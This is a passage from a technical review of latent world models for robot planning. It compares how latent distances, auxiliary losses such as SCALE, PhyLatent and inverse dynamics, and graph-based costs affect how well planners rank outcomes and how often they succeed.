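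Their method, SCALE, trains LeWM with an extra loss. At each training step it draws $K = 4{,}096$ pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes. For pair $k$, let $x_k$ be the squared latent distance and $y_k$ the squared distance between the states. After shifting and scaling each list to mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\tilde x_k\,\tilde y_k.$$

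It is 0 when the two distances are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are uncorrelated. The simulator must supply the true state during training, but the planner uses only images.

State labels might help only because they make the state easier to decode. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained a second model as a control, using the same labels but a different loss, which trained a small network to predict the state from the embedding. The table gives the rank correlation followed by the planning success rate, averaged over search budgets from 30 to 9,000 imagined futures. The planner is iCEM, a refinement of the cross-entropy method, and PointMaze is a task in which a ball must reach a position in a maze.

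| Task | LeWM | State prediction | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13, 63.9% | 0.18, 69.1% | 0.77, 68.3% | 0.70, 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18, 78.8% | 0.17, 80.0% | 0.53, 81.4% | 0.46, 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00, 64.3% | 0.03, 68.4% | 0.56, 70.8% | 0.46, 62.5% |
| Two-Room | 0.41, 82.5% | 0.41, 83.3% | 0.77, 92.7% | 0.85, 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52, 80.9% | 0.52, 78.7% | 0.80, 83.4% | 0.50, 90.4% |

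SCALE improved on LeWM by 2.5 to 10.2 points, and by 0.3 to 11.7 points with the ordinary cross-entropy method. SCALE also concentrated more of the variance in the leading directions on most tasks, and those directions predicted the state better than LeWM's did.

Two-Room provides the clearest evidence for calibrating the distance. LeWM already encoded the dot's position almost perfectly. Training it to predict the position barely changed the correlation or the success rate, while SCALE raised both.

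On Push-T, by contrast, higher correlation did not go with better planning. The control model did slightly better than SCALE, although its correlation was only 0.18, and DINO-WM did worst despite a correlation of 0.70. Relative to the spread of each model's embeddings, DINO-WM's prediction error was about eight times LeWM's, which may explain its low success rate. But if a correlation below 0.2 severely limited planning on Push-T, the control model should have done worse than SCALE.

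On Cube, the state labels also restored information to the embeddings. A linear probe for one component of the gripper's rotation did worse on LeWM's embeddings than guessing the average, but explained 99% of the variance after either kind of training with labels. A goal that specified the gripper's rotation would therefore benefit from the labels themselves, apart from any change in how strongly the rotation affects the distance. Predicting the state improved planning on Cube by 4.1 points, compared with 6.5 for SCALE.

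Giving more weight to the extra loss, which pushes towards the state distance, doesn't always help. In single training runs on PointMaze, success was 92% at a weight of 0.03, 83% at the standard 0.1 and 75% at 1.0, compared with 80% for LeWM. This may be because the straight-line distance between two positions ignores the maze's walls, although Two-Room also has a wall and success there kept rising with the weight.

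### The bound on choosing a plan

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly a planner can choose. Fix one start, one goal and $M$ candidate plans, and suppose the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted latent cost. Its *excess* is the squared state distance between its true outcome and the goal, minus the smallest such distance among the candidates. Then

$$\text{excess} \;\leq\; 2s_q\sqrt{M(1-\rho)} \;+\; \frac{2s_q}{s_z}\big(2C_zC_{\text{roll}} + C_{\text{roll}}^2\big).$$

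Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, across the $M$ true outcomes, between squared latent distance and squared state distance to the goal. The two lists of distances have standard deviations $s_z$ and $s_q$. The largest latent distance from a true outcome to the goal is $C_z$, and the largest prediction error is $C_{\text{roll}}$.

The first term accounts for errors in the distance. If $\rho = 1$, the two lists are identical after standardising, so the same plan comes first in both. Otherwise, $\rho$ determines how much the lists disagree in total, and the bound allows for the worst case, where they disagree only on the chosen plan and the best plan. The second term accounts for errors in the predictor and is zero if the predictions are exact.

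This worst-case bound is very pessimistic. With 300 candidates and exact predictions, it guarantees an excess of at most one standard deviation only if $\rho$ is at least 0.9992. If $\rho$ is below 0.5, the first term is larger than any gap that can occur among $M$ numbers with standard deviation $s_q$, so the bound gives no information. The bound separates the two sources of error, but can't predict a success rate. It also depends on the correlation among the outcomes competing for one goal, so we can't calculate it for Push-T from the value of 0.13 for random pairs of frames.

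### Near and far on Push-T

Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, measured whether LeWM confuses nearby goals. They took 4,000 Push-T scenes, redrew each with one feature changed, and recorded how far the embedding moved. Shifting the block by one pixel moved the embedding by 0.82 on average, while shifting the agent by one pixel moved it by 0.28. The median distance between unrelated scenes was 19.7.

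The effect of moving the block levels off at longer distances. A shift of 16 pixels moved the embedding by 59% of the distance between unrelated scenes, and a shift of 32 pixels moved it by 88%. The image is 224 pixels wide, and the task's position tolerance is about 9 pixels. Once the block's positions in two scenes are more than about 32 pixels apart, moving them further apart can add little to the latent distance. In a typical pair of scenes the positions are 51 pixels apart, so for most pairs in an overall correlation, the latent distance is already close to its ceiling.

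Bhosikar and colleagues obtained an overall rank correlation of 0.16, close to Hu and colleagues' 0.13, and then split the pairs by how far apart their states were.

| Pairs of scenes | Median distance between blocks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Closest 0.1% | 4 pixels | 0.57 |
| Closest 5% | 14 pixels | 0.41 |
| Remaining 95% | 53 pixels | 0.11 |

Restricting data to a narrow range usually lowers correlations, so the higher correlations among close pairs are good evidence that the latent distance tracks the state at short range.

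A second test undermines the idea of six state directions among 192. Bhosikar and colleagues gave one scene the block position and angle of another. On average, this alone moved the embedding by 99% of the squared distance between the two scenes. Changing only the block's position moved it by 90%, only the block's angle by 61%, and only the agent's position by 44%. These figures add up to more than 100% because the distance levels off, so two changes together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

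These figures are too large for 186 directions to hold something unrelated to the state. Push-T's plain images contain little apart from the agent and the block, so those directions must mostly encode further functions of the same few variables, like the waves in the example of the dot on a track. It took 52 directions to capture 90% of the embedding's response to block position across scenes. The direction of this response also changes as the block moves. After a shift of 2 to 4 pixels, the embedding has moved in almost the direction a tiny shift would predict (a cosine of at least 0.90), but after 32 pixels the cosine is only 0.28.

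So the effect of a single direction on the distance doesn't show how much a feature affects it. A linear probe may need only one combination of coordinates to read the block's position, but moving the block changes dozens of others as well. Changing one feature at a time, as in the test for feature suppression, measures the feature's whole effect. By that test, LeWM's distance on Push-T clearly separates goals that differ only in the block's angle, although the measurements cover just one trained model.

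The low correlation that Hu and colleagues found still matters for distant goals. If the block starts far from its target, the latent distance barely shows which of two outcomes is closer to the target. A reinforcement learner rewarded by this distance would get nearly the same reward across much of the table and a strong signal only near the goal.

Other tasks show a similar decline with distance. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) reports that, in a medium-sized PointMaze, the rank correlation between latent distance and the true number of steps to the goal is 0.82 within five action blocks but falls to 0.27 over ranges of up to 30 blocks.

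*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* tests whether the flattened distance causes plans to fail in Two-Room. The experiment kept a LeWM-type model frozen and replaced only the planning cost with the distance between positions decoded by a linear probe. Success rose from 26% to 88% for goals 100 steps away and went from 94% to 92% for goals 25 steps away. These results come from a single training run in one simple environment.

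### Ranking the plans a planner compares

Pairs of recorded frames only approximate the choices a planner faces. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) addresses those choices more directly. It defines a latent cost as *decision-metric aligned* if, for any two candidate plans, the first has a lower latent cost exactly when it has a lower real cost. Only the order matters because the cross-entropy method keeps the lowest-cost plans regardless of how much their costs differ.

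To measure this, they draw 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal. They predict each plan's latent distance from the goal, run the plan in the simulator to get its real distance, and compute the rank correlation between the two distances. They call the average *Plan-Real Spearman*. For LeWM it was 0.28 on Push-T, 0.50 on Reacher and 0.55 on Two-Room. On Cube, many random plans never touch the cube, so they have the same real distance from the goal. In some cases this is true of 63 of the 64 plans, which leaves almost nothing to rank.

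Wang and colleagues then compared versions of LeWM on Push-T after one pass through the training data. Adding an inverse-dynamics loss raised planning success from 49% to 64%, and also training a network to predict the action from the current and goal embeddings raised it to 93%. The probes' scores for the state, the action and the action towards the goal differed by at most 0.03 in explained variance between versions, too little to reveal the improvement. Plan-Real Spearman rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with the inverse-dynamics loss alone but was 0.41 with both additions, so it reflected the first gain but not the larger second one.

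One reason for caution is that the real cost Wang and colleagues compute on Push-T gives little weight to the block's angle. It is the plain distance between lists of seven numbers, which include positions in an arena 512 units wide, the block's angle in radians, and the agent's velocity. Turning the block half a circle counts no more than a position error of 3.14 units, although the task tolerates position errors of 20. A latent distance that ignored the block's angle could therefore score almost as well on this measure as one that tracked it.

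They also measured how the correlation changed during the search. For LeWM on Push-T, it was 0.40 among the initial random plans, 0.23 halfway through, and 0.04 among the 30 best plans at the end. The final correlation was close to zero for every version, including the one that succeeded in 93% of trials. By then, the remaining plans may all be good enough that their order doesn't affect success.

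These correlations combine prediction error with error in the latent distance, because the planner compares the goal with a predicted embedding. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They took 300 plans from the end of a LeWM search, ran each in the simulator, and encoded the resulting image. They ranked the plans by latent distance to the goal, once with the predicted embedding and once with the real one. The table compares their rank correlations for LeWM with those of Hu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues.

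| What the correlation covers | Push-T | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of frames | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Random plans, predicted outcomes | 0.28 | 0.50 | too many ties |
| Plans from the end of a search, predicted outcomes | 0.19 | 0.46 | near 0 |
| The same plans, real outcomes | 0.63 | 0.98 | near 0 |

The studies use different training runs and measure state error differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But the gap on Reacher is large, with the latent distance ranking real outcomes almost perfectly even though the correlation for random frames is only 0.18. Most of the planner's ranking errors there come from the predictor. On Cube, using real outcomes instead of predicted ones doesn't improve the ranking, so the low correlation for random frames reflects a problem with the distance. Min and colleagues' state error for Cube covers only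 the block's position, while the latent distance also responds to the arm.

A planner needs one good plan at the top of its ranking, but it doesn't need to rank all 300 plans correctly. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ran 128 plans from the end of each search and looked only at the one the model picked. They attributed a poor pick to the predictor if the same latent distance, applied to the real outcomes, would have picked a nearly optimal plan, and to the distance otherwise. Across LeWM on four tasks and DINO-WM on two, the predictor caused a poor pick in 28% to 94% of starting states and the distance in at most 20%. The 20% limit also holds for Cube, so a distance that ranks plans poorly overall can often still find a good one.

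This method probably understates the harm the distance does. The 128 plans come from a search that has already spent many rounds discarding plans with a large predicted latent distance. If the distance wrongly penalises a good outcome, the search is likely to drop the plans that lead there before anyone runs them in the simulator.

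## Cases in which the wrong configuration scores better

A low rank correlation shows that the latent distance orders outcomes badly on average, but not that a planner ever scored a wrong configuration better than a right one. Several studies from 2026 found such cases, mostly in planners built on LeWM. They looked for the cause using probes and the effective rank, and some also replaced the predictor with the simulator. This removes prediction error, so any remaining failures point to the distance as the cause.

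### Replaying failed plans

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) took failed LeWM trials on Cube, restored the simulator to the moment of the decision, and ran other action sequences the planner had considered in the same search.

In one trial, the plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while an alternative left it 1.49 cm away, within the 4 cm that the task allows. Zeng and colleagues encoded images of both outcomes and computed each one's squared latent distance to the goal. The distance was 207.37 for the failure and 345.24 for the success, so the wrong configuration scored better.

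The predictor was not used to compute these two costs. The arm's pose doesn't obviously explain them either, because the alternative was also closer to the goal over the whole physical state, gripper included (0.473 against 2.026 in standardised units). LeWM's embeddings may have lost a feature, but this is unlikely because probes usually recover the cube's position from them almost perfectly. The successful outcome's cost was almost as high as the 384 expected for a random scene under SIGReg's target, which suggests that the distance may rise steeply near the goal and then level off.

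In another trial, the error was in the prediction. The embeddings of the real outcomes ranked the two plans correctly, with a cost of 227.16 for the failed plan and 81.32 for a successful alternative. The predicted costs were 2.87 and 55.00, which reversed the order. The predictor had predicted that the failed plan would end almost exactly at the goal. A search for the lowest predicted cost will tend to find errors of this kind.

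In the remaining trial, Zeng and colleagues laid a faint checked pattern over the images. Restoring the original images for only the first round of planning was enough for the robot to succeed, even though the arm, the cube and the goal had not moved.

Zeng and colleagues picked these trials from the failures, so the replays don't show how common each error is. They also don't prove that a better score for one candidate would have changed the outcome, because the cross-entropy method executes a plan refitted to its best candidates rather than any single one.

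### How often near and far trade places

To estimate how common errors in the distance are, Zeng and colleagues took 3,000 frames of each task and sorted other frames by their true physical distance from each one. For a frame $x$, they drew a near frame $n$ from the closest quarter and a far frame $f$ from the farthest quarter. Their measure of *distinguishability collapse* is the percentage of comparisons in which

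$$d_z(x, f) \leq d_z(x, n),$$

where $d_z$ is the latent distance after scaling every embedding to unit length. Embeddings unrelated to the state would score about 50%. Despite its name, the measure doesn't detect merged states or lost rank, since an encoder could give every state its own embedding and still score 50%.

PhyLatent, their remedy, adds five losses to LeWM's training:

- A small network must read the true physical state from both encoded and predicted embeddings.
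- The embedding must stay the same when the image's brightness or colour changes.
- Predicted embeddings must match the real future ones after both pass through further small networks.
- Predictions for clearly different actions must differ.
- Another network must identify noise added to future embeddings.

The true state comes from the simulator, and the planner uses neither the state nor the extra networks.

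| Task | Near and far reversed, LeWM | Reversed, PhyLatent | Success, LeWM | Success, PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 45.5% | 32.8% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
| Two-Room | 47.7% | 26.7% | 83.2% | 96.8% |
| Reacher | 47.6% | 33.5% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Push-T | 38.4% | 30.7% | 84.5% | 85.5% |

LeWM's rates of 38% to 48% are close to chance, yet its planner succeeded in 70% to 85% of trials. The measure compares frames from across the data set, whereas the planner's goals were only 25 steps away, where the latent distance is more reliable. The remedy helped most when the cube had to move far. In a separate set of trials, it raised success from 27% to 60% in the quarter with the longest cube movements.

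On Reacher, the rate of reversals fell by 14 percentage points but success did not rise, possibly because of errors in prediction. Zeng and colleagues also measured how often the embeddings of real outcomes had the right order but the predicted embeddings reversed it. Over the planner's full horizon, this rate fell from 14.5% to 7.7% on Cube but barely changed on Reacher (15.5% to 15.1%). When they removed the loss that matches predicted to real futures, Reacher's distinguishability collapse improved further, to 27.8%, but planning success dropped to 33.5%. Tuning the encoder by distinguishability collapse alone would therefore have led to a much worse planner.

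The true-state loss produced most of the gains on Cube and Two-Room, by itself raising success to 80.7% and 96.3%. It also restored information about the gripper's pose on Cube, where a linear probe explained 65% of the variance before the remedy and 98% after it. The score for the cube's pose barely changed. So, as with SCALE's state labels, the distance alone can't explain the better success rate. Zeng and colleagues tested one trained model per task, and PhyLatent was not robust to every change of appearance. With a textured pattern over the images, it beat LeWM on Cube (78% against 58%) but did far worse on Reacher (45% against 83%).

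### False minima in Two-Room

The image in Two-Room depends only on the dot's position, so researchers can map the planner's cost at every position. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* did this for LeWM at points 4 pixels apart. Each map had a basin around the goal but also low-cost regions far away. In every failed trial, the dot stayed stuck in one area until time ran out. For one start and goal, the rank correlation between the cost and the length of the shortest route was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal and −0.17 over the whole map.

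The encoder still preserved the dot's position. Three methods that rebuild a map from each embedding's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between rebuilt and true distances. Two methods that rely on straight-line geometry placed parts of the rooms on top of each other and reached only 0.52 and 0.32. The embeddings therefore seem to lie on a curved surface, like a loosely rolled sheet of paper, where points far apart along the sheet can be close in a straight line. Unlike an encoder that records only the cosine of an angle, this one keeps all positions distinct, so a better distance measure can still separate them.

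The study's alternative, the *Neighborhood Graph Cost*, links two training embeddings if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, then measures the shortest path through the links. The encoder and predictor stay the same. The table gives success rates for the most distant goals tested, both with LeWM's predictor and with the simulator instead.

| Task and distance | Straight line, LeWM's predictor | Straight line, simulator | Path, LeWM's predictor | Path, simulator |
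|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 75 steps | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 100 steps | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In Two-Room, exact predictions did not improve results with the straight-line cost, so the problem is the folded geometry. On Cube, the distance and the predictor both contribute to the failures. On Push-T, most trials failed even with both corrections. The study suggests that contact may explain some of the remaining failures, since a gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it but may have nearly the same embedding as one that holds it.

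The graph could also help just by steering the planner away from predicted embeddings unlike any in the training data. To test this, the researchers kept the graph's points but measured straight-line distances between them. Averaged over a larger set of trials, success in Two-Room at 75 steps was 41% with straight lines, 27% with the ordinary cost and 95% with the shortest path, so most of the gain came from following the surface.

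### A cost that falls as the agent moves away

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* found the same weakness in another LeWM-type model of Two-Room by comparing 7,140 pairs of positions. The average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, rose to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, and fell to 19.9 beyond 150. A planner that minimizes latent distance can therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failed trials with goals 100 steps away, the agent ended farther from the goal than it started.

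Prediction error was too small to explain this. At 75 steps ahead, the predictor's error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead. The embeddings also encode the position almost perfectly, as noted earlier.

Across four trained models, success followed the rank correlation between latent and true distance. Loss of rank doesn't fit the results, since a model with an effective rank of 18.6 reached 66% of the distant goals, while one with an effective rank of 67.8 reached 26%.

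| Model | Rank correlation with true distance | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 80% |
| B | 0.85 | 66% |
| C | 0.45 | 26% |
| D (LeWM's released weights) | 0.42 | 14% |

Each model was trained only once, and A and B differed from C and D in several training settings, so the comparison can't show what spoiled the geometry. Folding would explain a distance that falls again, but the study doesn't test for it.

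Planning with model C's decoded positions reached 88% of the distant goals. A cost trained to estimate the number of steps between two frames reached 98%, although it tracked straight-line distance less closely. For pairs of positions equally far apart, this learned cost was 24% higher when the wall stood between them, whereas the squared latent distance was 4% lower. On the released weights, the learned cost did worse than decoded positions, at 34% against 70%. That model's predictor was less accurate, and the learned cost was unreliable on imagined embeddings that looked unlike real ones, so repairing the distance can expose errors in the predictor.

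### Three ways to prevent collapse, tested on distant goals

Hu compared a moving-average target, VICReg's penalties and LeWM's Gaussian penalty, using the same network design and data. Each of the four simulated worlds has an event the agent can't undo: a cup tips over, the agent walks off a cliff, a box ends up against a wall, or a balanced pole falls.

When the goal was three steps away, planners with VICReg or the Gaussian penalty succeeded in at least 96% of trials. At the greatest distances (40 steps for the cup and 15 for the pole), planners often failed with all three mechanisms. The range in the table runs from the best mechanism to the worst.

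| World | Failures with the three mechanisms | Failures with Hu's method |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 38–52% | 0% |
| Cliff | 41–76% | 1% |
| Box | 29–68% | 4% |
| Pole | 49–65% | 33% |

Neither rank loss nor prediction error explains the failures of VICReg and the Gaussian penalty. Their effective ranks were high, and even with exact predictions they failed in 41% to 42% of the cliff trials and 46% to 54% of the cup trials. Most of the cup and cliff failures were irreversible events. A tipped cup looks much like an upright one in the same place, so the two get similar embeddings, and an ordinary distance is the same in both directions even when the agent can move in only one. The wrong state therefore scores well even though the agent can never reach the goal from it.

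The moving-average target is the only one of the three with clear signs of rank loss. Its effective rank in the pole world was 1.6 out of 32, close to complete collapse. Even so, its planner reached 82% of the nearby goals there, but only 11% in the cliff world.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) also reports failures on distant goals with exact dynamics. Changing the distance formula did not help. The study compared squared Euclidean distance with the cosine of the angle between embeddings over 421 goal settings. Planning reached equally far with either measure for four of the five encoders, and did worse with the Euclidean distance for the fifth.

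### Agents trained on an embedding reward

Direct evidence from reinforcement learning is scarcer, because a policy can fail for many reasons during training. An early example is in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), which considered the cosine similarity between latent states as a reward for reaching goal images. A robot can match its own pose to the image much more easily than it can move the objects, and the resulting policies ignored the objects. A reward based on the estimated number of steps left puts more weight on the objects, because the robot can correct its own pose in a few steps. The fault lies in how the distance weights each feature, since nothing suggests that the embedding had lost the objects.

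Protopapa and colleagues measured how much GORDON depends on its success classifier. In one task, a robot opens a box and puts two shoes in it, using a separate policy and goal embedding for each stage.

| Reward | Opens box | Places first shoe | Places second shoe | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance only | 86% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent distance and classifier's bonus | 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
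| True success bonus only | 99% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The classifier's success means that the frozen embeddings contain at least some information about whether a shoe is in place, but the latent distance alone evidently reflected too little of it. The distance still helped guide the robot. With only a bonus for true success, the robot never learned to place the second shoe, and adding the distance to that bonus raised the rate to 80%. These results don't show that a wrong placement ever scored better than a right one, because the distance may only have been too flat near the goal for the policy to learn the last few movements.

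A comparison in the same study does show a reversal. Protopapa and colleagues scored recorded successes and failures with XIRL, an older reward based on the distance between image embeddings. These rewards are negative, so a total closer to zero is better. With the scene's original colours, the average total for successes was 0.90 times as far below zero as the average for failures, so successes scored better. After they changed the colours, the ratio was 1.76, so failures scored better. They did not train an agent on the recoloured scenes.

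Embeddings with too many active coordinates, the opposite of dimensional collapse, can also make an inferred reward too spread out. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) studies agents that learn many policies before they know their task. Given some states labelled with rewards, the agent fits a vector $z_r$ so that $\psi(s)^\top z_r$ approximates the reward, where $\psi(s)$ is the embedding of state $s$, and then runs the policy for $z_r$. If almost all the labels are zero, coordinates unrelated to the task correlate by chance with the few nonzero labels, and the fitted reward stands out less around the goal. A penalty that concentrates each embedding in fewer coordinates sharpened the reward and raised average success on 45 tasks from 38.0% to 48.4%.

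### Wrong outcomes that beat the average attempt

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest case of training that reinforces the wrong configuration. Its main reward is Robometer, a model that judges from camera images and a written instruction whether a robot has succeeded. Latent distances should be open to the same kind of failure, although Robometer is not one.

Suppose training maximises a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting policy. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. For a type of outcome $c$ and a strong penalty, this gives approximately

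$$\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(c)}{p_{\text{before}}(c)} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]}{\beta}.$$

An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the average attempt, so a wrong outcome can become more common even if the right one would score higher. This matters early in training, when the average is low because most attempts achieve nothing.

The robot had to either open the middle drawer or stack a red cube that had a similar decoy next to it. The table shows Robometer's average scores before training and the share of attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer or stacked the wrong cube.

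| Task | Wrong object | Right object | All attempts | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, policy 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 14%, 25% |
| Drawer, policy 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 17%, 20% |
| Stacking | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 20%, 69% |

For drawer policy 1, opening the correct drawer scored slightly higher than opening the wrong one, yet both became more common after training. Success rose by 10 percentage points, so a designer who watched only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings. Training the same policy on the simulator's measure of task completion raised success by 14 points and left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged. On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, up from 8% before training.

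The cause resembles a representation merging two goals. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. In a more limited set of experiments, wrong-object outcomes also increased under LIV, a reward that compares the embedding of the final image with the embedding of the instruction. This reward is close to a latent distance, with the goal given in words.

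The repair returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place before rendering and scoring the images. This works because it removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After training on the repaired reward, the wrong-object rate was 16% for drawer policy 1 and 0% for stacking. The repair requires a simulator.

### Why random goal codes did little harm

In Sakib and colleagues' maze experiments, random goal codes did as well as exact ones, although the random codes had a correlation of only 0.004 with the true distances. Learned codes did no better, with a 32.2% success rate in the large maze. Of nine comparisons between exact and learned codes, covering five mazes and two learning algorithms, six showed no clear difference, two favoured the exact codes and one favoured the learned codes.

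The reward did not depend on the codes, so they served only as labels that specified the policy's goal. For example, a track could have four cells, each with an arbitrary number as its code, and the goal in cell 4.

| Cell | Code | Distance from the goal's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 (goal) | 2 | 0 |

A policy trained with a correct reward can learn that code 2 means "go right", so the numbering doesn't matter. But if the reward is itself the negative distance between codes, cell 3 gets the worst score although it is next to the goal. An agent in cell 2 has to accept a lower reward before it can reach a higher one, so a planner that looks one step ahead would stay where it is. No cells have merged in either case. A policy's input has to tell goals apart, but a reward or planning cost also has to put states in a useful order.

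The finding therefore means that the risk is considerably smaller for the many goal-conditioned agents whose reward comes from the true state, but not for a LeWM planner or an agent trained on latent distance alone.

How clearly the network could distinguish states did matter in the same experiments. In the large maze, one algorithm reached only 15.7% success with the raw goal, about half the rate with random codes. Using random codes for the agent's position instead of the goal raised the success rate by 40 percentage points. All these tasks were mazes in which the agent received exact measurements, including its coordinates. The gains from encoding its position did not carry over to manipulation. Sakib and colleagues did not test images, where an encoder could give two goals the same code before the policy receives them.

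## Training signals that keep goal-relevant features

With a penalty on the spread of the embeddings, the rest of the training still determines which features they encode. Robot recordings usually include information that could help select these features, such as the robot's actions and, in a simulator, the true position of every object. Most experiments that use this information test planners with LeWM's encoder and search procedure, not agents trained by reinforcement learning.

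### Predicting the action from two embeddings

An *inverse-dynamics* model $h$ receives two successive embeddings and predicts the action taken between them. Its loss, which also trains the encoder, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \|h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2.$$

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) adds this loss to the ordinary prediction loss with a weight $\lambda$ and drops SIGReg, so the added loss is the only thing preventing complete collapse. If every image had the same embedding, $h$ would always receive the same input and could output only one action. The best single guess is the average action, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the actions. Any lower loss requires embeddings that contain information about the action.

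Suppose each action moves a dot by independent horizontal and vertical amounts, both with variance 1. A constant embedding gives a loss of 2, an embedding of the horizontal position alone gives 1, and an embedding of both positions gives 0. The loss therefore penalises dimensional collapse too, but only along directions that the action changes. The weight $\lambda$ also has to be large enough. A value of 0.1 worked best on Two-Room but led to collapse and nearly random planning on Reacher. Ivashkov and colleagues settled on weights ranging from 0.1 to 30.

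Together, the two losses favour features the agent controls. Recording a controlled dot lowers the action loss and, if the dot moves predictably, adds no prediction error. Recording a dot that moves at random adds prediction error without helping recover the action. Recording a fixed background changes neither loss, whereas in LeWM it helps satisfy the Gaussian penalty.

Ivashkov and colleagues checked this with coloured dots on a white canvas and a 64-dimensional embedding. With one controlled dot, two directions held nearly all the variance, which counts as severe dimensional collapse. Every goal position still had its own embedding, and a grid of dot positions became a nearly square grid of embeddings. When they added a dot that moved at random, the number of active directions stayed at two.

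They then replaced the dot with a triangle that moved and turned in every recording, and varied only which of its movements counted as actions. A decoder trained on the frozen embeddings drew a sharp triangle at the right angle when the actions included rotation, but a blurred blob in the right place when they covered only position. With the position-only embeddings, two goal photographs that differed only in the triangle's angle would have had nearly the same embedding. This doesn't harm an agent that can't turn the triangle, but it would matter if the recorded actions had left out one of the robot's motors.

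### What the action doesn't reveal

In Push-T, the actions move the agent, and the block moves only when the agent pushes it. A linear probe on the sensorimotor model's embeddings explained 99% of the variance in the agent's position but only 66% of the variance in the block's orientation. With SIGReg instead of the action loss, it explained 95% for the agent's position and 93% for the block's orientation. A nonlinear probe explained 88% of the variance in the block's orientation with the sensorimotor model and 99% with SIGReg, so the sensorimotor model still encoded most of the information about orientation. It may have done so because the recordings show expert demonstrations, in which the block's pose helps to predict what the demonstrator does next.

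The same kind of correlation can also preserve a useless feature. If a demonstrator always starts pushing when a lamp turns green, recording the lamp's color helps predict the action even though the robot can't control the lamp.

An encoder trained with the action loss can also miss delayed effects. If pressing a button opens a door ten steps later, the hand's movement is enough to identify the action, so the loss does not train the encoder to represent the door.

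Even features that the agent controls directly can merge. For example, suppose an agent moves on a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, by stepping left, stepping right or staying put, and the encoder records only the remainder when the cell's number is divided by 3. The remainders before and after a move determine the action, and the first remainder and the action determine the second, so both losses can be zero even though cells 1 and 4 have the same embedding. Training the encoder to predict the first action from embeddings two steps apart would separate them, because an agent that goes from cell 0 to cell 4 in two steps must have stepped left first, while one that ends in cell 1 must have first stepped right or stayed put.

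Ivashkov and colleagues review earlier proofs that predictions over several steps can recover everything the agent controls. Those proofs assume finitely many states and actions, among other conditions, so Ivashkov and colleagues don't claim the guarantee for their own continuous tasks.

A theorem about JEPAs without an inverse-dynamics loss has a similar limit. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable objective recovers each of $d$ state variables separately if $2d+1$ actions change the transitions in sufficiently varied ways. This condition requires a $2d \times 2d$ matrix comparing the actions' effects to be invertible. A variable that no action affects contributes two rows of zeros, so the matrix has no inverse and the theorem does not apply. In Push-T, no action affects the block when the agent is too far away to touch it.

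### Decoding the difference between embeddings

*Delta-JEPA*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), predicts the action from $z_{t+1} - z_t$ instead of from the two embeddings side by side. They argue that a network given both embeddings can find clues to the action in just one of them, without representing the change. Their decoder recovers five consecutive actions from the difference between the embeddings before and after them. The table gives planning success on 500 test trajectories per task.

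| Training | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 74.9% | 79.9% | 84.5% | 64.1% |
| Action from both embeddings | 95.9% | 80.3% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| Action from their difference | 100.0% | 81.3% | 89.1% | 79.3% |

Using the difference helped most on Push-T, where decoding from both embeddings had done worse than LeWM. As with the sensorimotor model, planning improved even though a linear probe recovered the block's position less well than it did from LeWM's embeddings (a correlation of 0.93 against 0.98).

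The decoder can amplify small differences, as a probe can, so the action loss doesn't guarantee that a controlled feature will have much effect on the latent distance. The loss also doesn't always keep such a feature recoverable by a probe. On Cube, the actions control five quantities, including the gripper's rotation about the vertical axis. A nonlinear probe could not recover this rotation from Delta-JEPA's embeddings (correlation −0.07) but could recover it from PLDM's in the same study (0.93). The decoder needs only the change in rotation to recover the action, and rotation may also account for too little of the total action error to matter much in training.

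### A matched comparison with LeWM

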